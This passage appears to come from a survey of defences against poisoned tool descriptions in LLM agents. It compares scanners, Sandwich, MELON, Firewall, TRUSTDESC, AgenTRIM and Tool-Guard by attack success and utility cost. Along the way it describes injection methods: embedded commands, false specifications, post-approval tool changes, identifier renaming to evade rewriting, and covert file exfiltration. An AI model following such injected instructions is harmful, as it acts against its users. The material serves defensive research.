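A developer can also protect an agent without fine-tuning, by changing the tool descriptions its model reads or checking the tool calls it writes. Some of these defences avoid the loss in ordinary tool use, but one lowered an agent's benign utility by 30 points, about twice the drop in tool-selection accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured after training. Fine-tuning is therefore not the only cause of the loss. Whether a defence avoids it depends largely on whether the defence brings in information that the description lacks.

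### Judging the same text again

The defence that uses the fewest resources is a scanner that checks each description when the agent connects to a server. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 legitimate descriptions (7.2%). The phrase check alone caught all 20 attacks, so the other two checks added only false alarms.

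Six of the nine flagged descriptions mention a related tool, as in "Use read_text_file instead". An agent needs this guidance to choose between tools such as `read_file` and `open_document`. A host that rejects such a description loses the tool, and one that deletes the sentence makes it harder for the agent to choose.

Other defences act while the agent is working. Dai and colleagues tested three of them against GRAFT, with the undefended Qwen3.8-27B as the agent's model:

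- Sandwich repeats the user's request after untrusted text, to keep the model on task.
- MELON runs the task again with a neutral request in place of the user's. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from an injection.
- Firewall uses one language model to remove unnecessary data from the arguments of a call and another to clean the tool's output.

The table gives GRAFT's success rate in per cent, including a test with everything switched on at once.

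| Defence | MSB | MCP-SafetyBench | MCPTox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 100.0 | 88.0 |
| Five detectors | 93.8 | 100.0 | 72.0 |
| Sandwich | 100.0 | 94.4 | 86.7 |
| MELON | 81.2 | 77.8 | 81.3 |
| Firewall | 93.8 | 88.9 | 64.0 |
| All of these | 81.2 | 66.7 | 50.7 |

Repeating the user's request does little against GRAFT, which makes the attacker's value look like part of fulfilling that request. MELON looks for calls that don't depend on the request, but the calls GRAFT produces usually do. Firewall's first filter uses the tool description to determine which data a call needs, so a false specification can mislead it too.

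The full set worked much better against commands. On MCPTox, it cut CTH-Luna's success from 86.7% to 21.3% and MCP-ITP's from 85.3% to 10.7%.

Dai and colleagues did not report how many clean tasks the agent completed with these defences. They counted how often each one flagged an unpoisoned description, but that measure doesn't apply to Sandwich, which doesn't flag descriptions.

### Writing the description from the code

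Ye and colleagues designed TRUSTDESC to discard the supplier's description and write a new one from the tool's code. It has three stages:

1. SliceMin finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool and collects the code that this function can reach. A language model then removes branches the tool never uses. In one spreadsheet server, a shared function can add grid lines to a chart, but the chart tool never passes the option that turns them on. A description based on all the code would promise a feature the tool doesn't have.
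2. DescGen has a language model write a summary, a list of functions and an input schema from the remaining code. It first deletes all comments, where a supplier could plant false claims. It also shortens function and variable names to 20 characters and removes promotional words from them.
3. DynVer turns each testable statement into a small task. An agent carries out the task with the tool, and a language model judges from the log whether the statement was true. DynVer removes statements that fail and those that no test run could check. One draft wrongly stated that a tool adds a missing equals sign to spreadsheet formulas. The test run produced an error, and the final description told the agent to include the sign.

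The supplier's wording therefore never reaches the agent. Ye and colleagues applied TRUSTDESC to seven publicly known attacks, five explicit and two implicit, and found none of the malicious instructions or misleading terms in the new descriptions. They compared the texts but did not run an agent.

An attacker who expects TRUSTDESC can still choose the names in the code. To test this, Ye and colleagues had a language model rename functions and variables in 12 tools over 15 rounds, then offered agents each altered tool alongside its original. Agents chose the altered version between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. They stress that the rate did not rise over the rounds, but an attacker needs only one successful round. Still, if each round used about 48 tasks, as the main test suggests, the best of 15 rounds could easily exceed 60% by chance.

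### Its effect on ordinary tasks

Ye and colleagues tested the new descriptions on 208 tasks without attacks, using 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. A task counted as completed only if the agent called the intended tool and achieved the goal, so the test partly measures tool selection. The agent completed 84.1% of tasks with the original descriptions and 87.7% with the new ones, averaged over four models that wrote them. The gain is 3.6 percentage points, and the paper's headline figure of 4.3% is the relative improvement.

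The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers derived half of the tasks from the generated descriptions. A large hidden loss is very unlikely, though, because at most two tasks succeeded only with the original descriptions, whichever model wrote the new ones. A drop of 15 points would have meant about 31 fewer successful tasks.

Many of the original descriptions were poor, which helps to explain the improvement. Seven of the 52 tools had no descriptions of their arguments, and only 16 had complete and detailed documentation. When asked to sum five spreadsheet cells, the agent with the original descriptions chose a general data-writing tool over the formula tool, whose description was too brief. This bypassed the formula tool's safety checks. With the new descriptions, the agent chose the formula tool. Suppliers who already document their tools well would probably gain less.

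The new descriptions also reflected real differences between tools. When a tool competed with a copy that lacked one of its features, agents chose the copy 18.8% of the time. But when the copy lacked only security checks, they chose it 41.6% of the time, not far below chance.

Writing a description took 25.7 seconds and cost $0.013 per tool with Gemini 3 Flash. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, which produced the best results, it took 52 seconds and cost $0.106. This happens once, when the user installs the tool. The new descriptions raised the cost of running a task by 0.3% and reduced the time by 1.7%, apparently because the agent made fewer failed calls.

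TRUSTDESC can also remove true claims. Suppose `reader_a` is better than `reader_b` at reading scanned contracts. If neither the code nor a few test runs reveal this, both tools will get similar descriptions and the agent will have to guess. The method overcomes the limit on judging from text alone only where the code or a test run shows whether a claim is true.

### When the code is unavailable

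Ye and colleagues exclude closed-source and remote tools because outsiders cannot verify their code. This restriction is serious, as they had to drop 8 of the 20 servers they first sampled because these were remote or required paid accounts. `open_document` has the same problem, since it sends files to its developer's server. Someone inspecting the code on the user's laptop might see the upload but not what happens to the file afterwards.

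One defence is to have a third party check a tool's code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that registries require evidence that a tool's description matches its code before they publish it, especially for high-impact tools. The user then has to trust the registry, and for a remote server, the check remains valid only while the server runs the code that the registry checked.

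Another defence is to learn what a tool does by running it. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) combines this with code analysis. It lists the agent's tools from the code or, if the code is missing, from the agent's own account of them. It then prompts the agent to use each tool, records the inputs and outputs, and has a language model write a one-sentence description from them. It found 99.7% of the tools when it had the code and 93.8% when it started from the agent's account.

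The researchers tested these descriptions against two kinds of attack. In the first, a tool's description contained an instruction to call another tool first. These attacks often succeeded against undefended agents, but never after AgenTRIM had rewritten the descriptions. In the second, a malicious tool with a promotional description competed with five legitimate tools that did the same job. After rewriting, its share of the requests fell towards one in six, the rate expected from random choice.

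A random choice still sends some users to the malicious tool. In this test, the promoted tools also secretly copied a protected file. A tool's inputs and outputs don't show what else it does, and the rewritten description of the weather tool mentions only that it retrieves weather information for a location.

Betser and colleagues also corrupted tool descriptions in AgentDojo without adding an attack. As the number of wrong descriptions grew, the undefended agent completed fewer tasks, while AgenTRIM's performance stayed stable. Verified descriptions therefore help with accidental errors as well as attacks.

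A remote server can also behave well during testing and change later. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) studies such servers and proposes a monitor that watches their traffic without knowing the correct answers. The monitor reduced attacks based on deception, but when a server stopped providing its service, the monitor could only detect the failure. The paper argues that any monitor that doesn't know the correct answers has this limit.

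A host can easily detect changes to a tool's description by storing a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated an attack in which a tool changes after the user has approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a hash of the description. But a hash won't detect a description that was false from the start, or a change to the remote code behind an unchanged description.

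### Checking the call

*Think Twice Before You Act* proposes Tool-Guard, a defence that needs no source code. It targets poisoned descriptions that affect other tools, such as an account-balance tool's description containing an instruction for the agent to make a payment first.

Before the host runs a call, Tool-Guard checks whether the call is a plausible step towards the user's goal and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier tool outputs. If the call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves the tool to a separate "influenced" list, and the agent plans the step again.

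In this example, the payment tool goes on the influenced list, although it is legitimate, to separate it from the balance tool's poisoned description. At each step, the model plans once with the tools on the influenced list and once with all the others, so every tool stays available. If the user does want to make a payment, the model can plan it without reading the poisoned description.

The researchers compared Tool-Guard with five existing defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. They poisoned about 40% of the tools with explicit commands. The existing defences were:

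- a system prompt that tells the model to ignore unnecessary instructions in descriptions
- a filter that removes tools irrelevant to the task
- repetition of the user's request after each tool call
- DRIFT and Progent, which generate security rules for the task and restrict the agent's calls accordingly

Each cell in the table gives the percentage without the defence, then with it. The undefended figures differ because the researchers reran the undefended agent for each comparison and adapted the attack to DRIFT and Progent.

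| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 80.4 → 76.3 | 44.3 → 64.9 | 42.3 → 19.6 |
| Tool filter | 78.4 → 69.1 | 48.5 → 55.7 | 42.3 → 10.3 |
| Repeated request | 76.3 → 85.6 | 50.5 → 57.7 | 39.2 → 43.3 |
| DRIFT | 76.3 → 68.0 | 54.6 → 44.3 | 20.6 → 24.7 |
| Progent | 73.2 → 43.3 | 48.5 → 13.4 | 32.0 → 19.6 |
| Tool-Guard | 76.3 → 72.2 | 54.6 → 58.8 | 43.3 → 2.1 |

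Tool-Guard stopped far more attacks than the other defences and reduced benign utility by only four tasks out of 97. Progent reduced it by 29 tasks, so a defence outside the model can harm ordinary tool use as much as a bad training recipe. The tool filter reduced it by nine tasks, eight of them in the office suite, presumably because it removed tools that the agent needed.

Repeated runs suggest that Tool-Guard lowers GPT-4o's benign utility by more than the paper implies when it describes the defence as preserving utility. Benign utility averaged 69.1% over five runs with the defence and 76.8% over the six undefended runs in the table, a difference too large to attribute to ordinary variation between runs. It did not fall for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Haiku, all of which are now old.

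The researchers tested Tool-Guard's checks alone, without the separate lists. Attack success stayed at 2.1%, but benign utility was only 55.7% and utility under attack was 26.8%. The checks therefore stop the attacks, and the separate lists let the agent finish its task after a rejected call.

The Tool-Guard paper is less clear about how strictly the defence separates the tools. It describes two planning queries that each show the model one list of tools, but the prompt in its appendix contains both lists and an instruction to choose from one. If the tests used that prompt, the poisoned descriptions remained in the model's context. The paper also states that the checks are never given tool descriptions, but the prompt it prints for the first check includes the description of the tool being called.

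Tool-Guard would probably not help much with the choice between two file readers. If a poisoned description led the agent to open a private key with `open_document`, the second check could flag the call because the user never mentioned that file. But if a false claim of accuracy led the agent to open the plain-text report with `open_document` instead of `read_file`, the call would suit the request and contain the right path, so both checks should pass it. Values like GRAFT's might also get through when the request doesn't specify them, because the second check accepts reasonable defaults. The researchers tested only commands.

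AgenTRIM also checks calls, but only calls to tools it labels high-risk, which by default are those that change something. At a step that needs such tools, it exposes only the ones the agent has proposed to use. At other steps, the agent keeps all the low-risk tools. Against injections in tool outputs on AgentDojo, AgenTRIM cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 24.3% to 2.3% and raised benign utility from 71.1% to 77.1%. The running summary of completed work that AgenTRIM gives the agent probably contributed to the gain, since utility dropped markedly without it. With GPT-4o-mini, benign utility fell slightly, from 67.4% to 66.0%.

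AgenTRIM's default labels can understate the risk of tools that read files. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved getting the agent to visit a website, which AgenTRIM treats as low-risk because it only retrieves information. It might classify `open_document` the same way, even though the tool uploads the user's file.

### What the defences cost

These defences differ in both the kind and the size of their drawbacks. The table also includes asking the user to confirm actions, which *Replication of Agentic Security Events* tested with a simulated user.

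| Defence | Information it adds | Effect on ordinary work | Extra time or computation | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTDESC | Code and test runs | 3.6 points more tasks completed | 26 to 97 seconds per tool, once | Required |
| AgenTRIM | Test runs, and code if available | From 1 point lost to 6 gained | About 1.8 times the time and twice the cost per task | Useful |
| Tool-Guard | None | From about 8 points lost to 9 gained | 3.7 times the time and 1.45 times the tokens per task | Not needed |
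| Description scanner | None | 7.2% of honest descriptions flagged | Negligible | Not needed |
| Hash of the description | The version the user approved | Not reported | Negligible | Not needed |
| User confirmation | The user's judgement | 26% of tasks completed, against 40% | The user's attention | Not needed |

The figure for user confirmation comes from only 27 sessions, so the drop could be due to chance. The ranges for AgenTRIM and Tool-Guard reflect differences between models, and some of Tool-Guard's apparent gains come from single runs.

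Tool-Guard uses no outside information. It compares the call with the user's request rather than only judging the description again, which is enough to catch an attacker's attempt to make a payment the user never asked for. It can also reject legitimate actions that resemble an attack. The researchers think this explains some of its failures on tasks such as sending a colleague a summary of an article.

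Of these defences, only TRUSTDESC and AgenTRIM can replace a false claim with a tested one, and neither shows a substantial loss on ordinary tasks. Resisting poisoned descriptions therefore doesn't always make agents worse at choosing tools, at least when someone can inspect or test the tools. But their results on ordinary tasks are not directly comparable with Dai and colleagues' measurement of clean tool-selection accuracy, and neither defence has been tested against GRAFT, though TRUSTDESC should remove GRAFT's false specifications along with the rest of the supplier's text.

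A host could also combine verified descriptions with resistance training. If the host rewrote the description of every tool it can inspect, poisoned descriptions would be rarer, and the training's 15-point loss on clean requests would be harder to justify. But if the training used an adapter, the host could turn the adapter on only when an unverified tool is in the context. Although untested, this would limit the loss to requests where the training might be useful.
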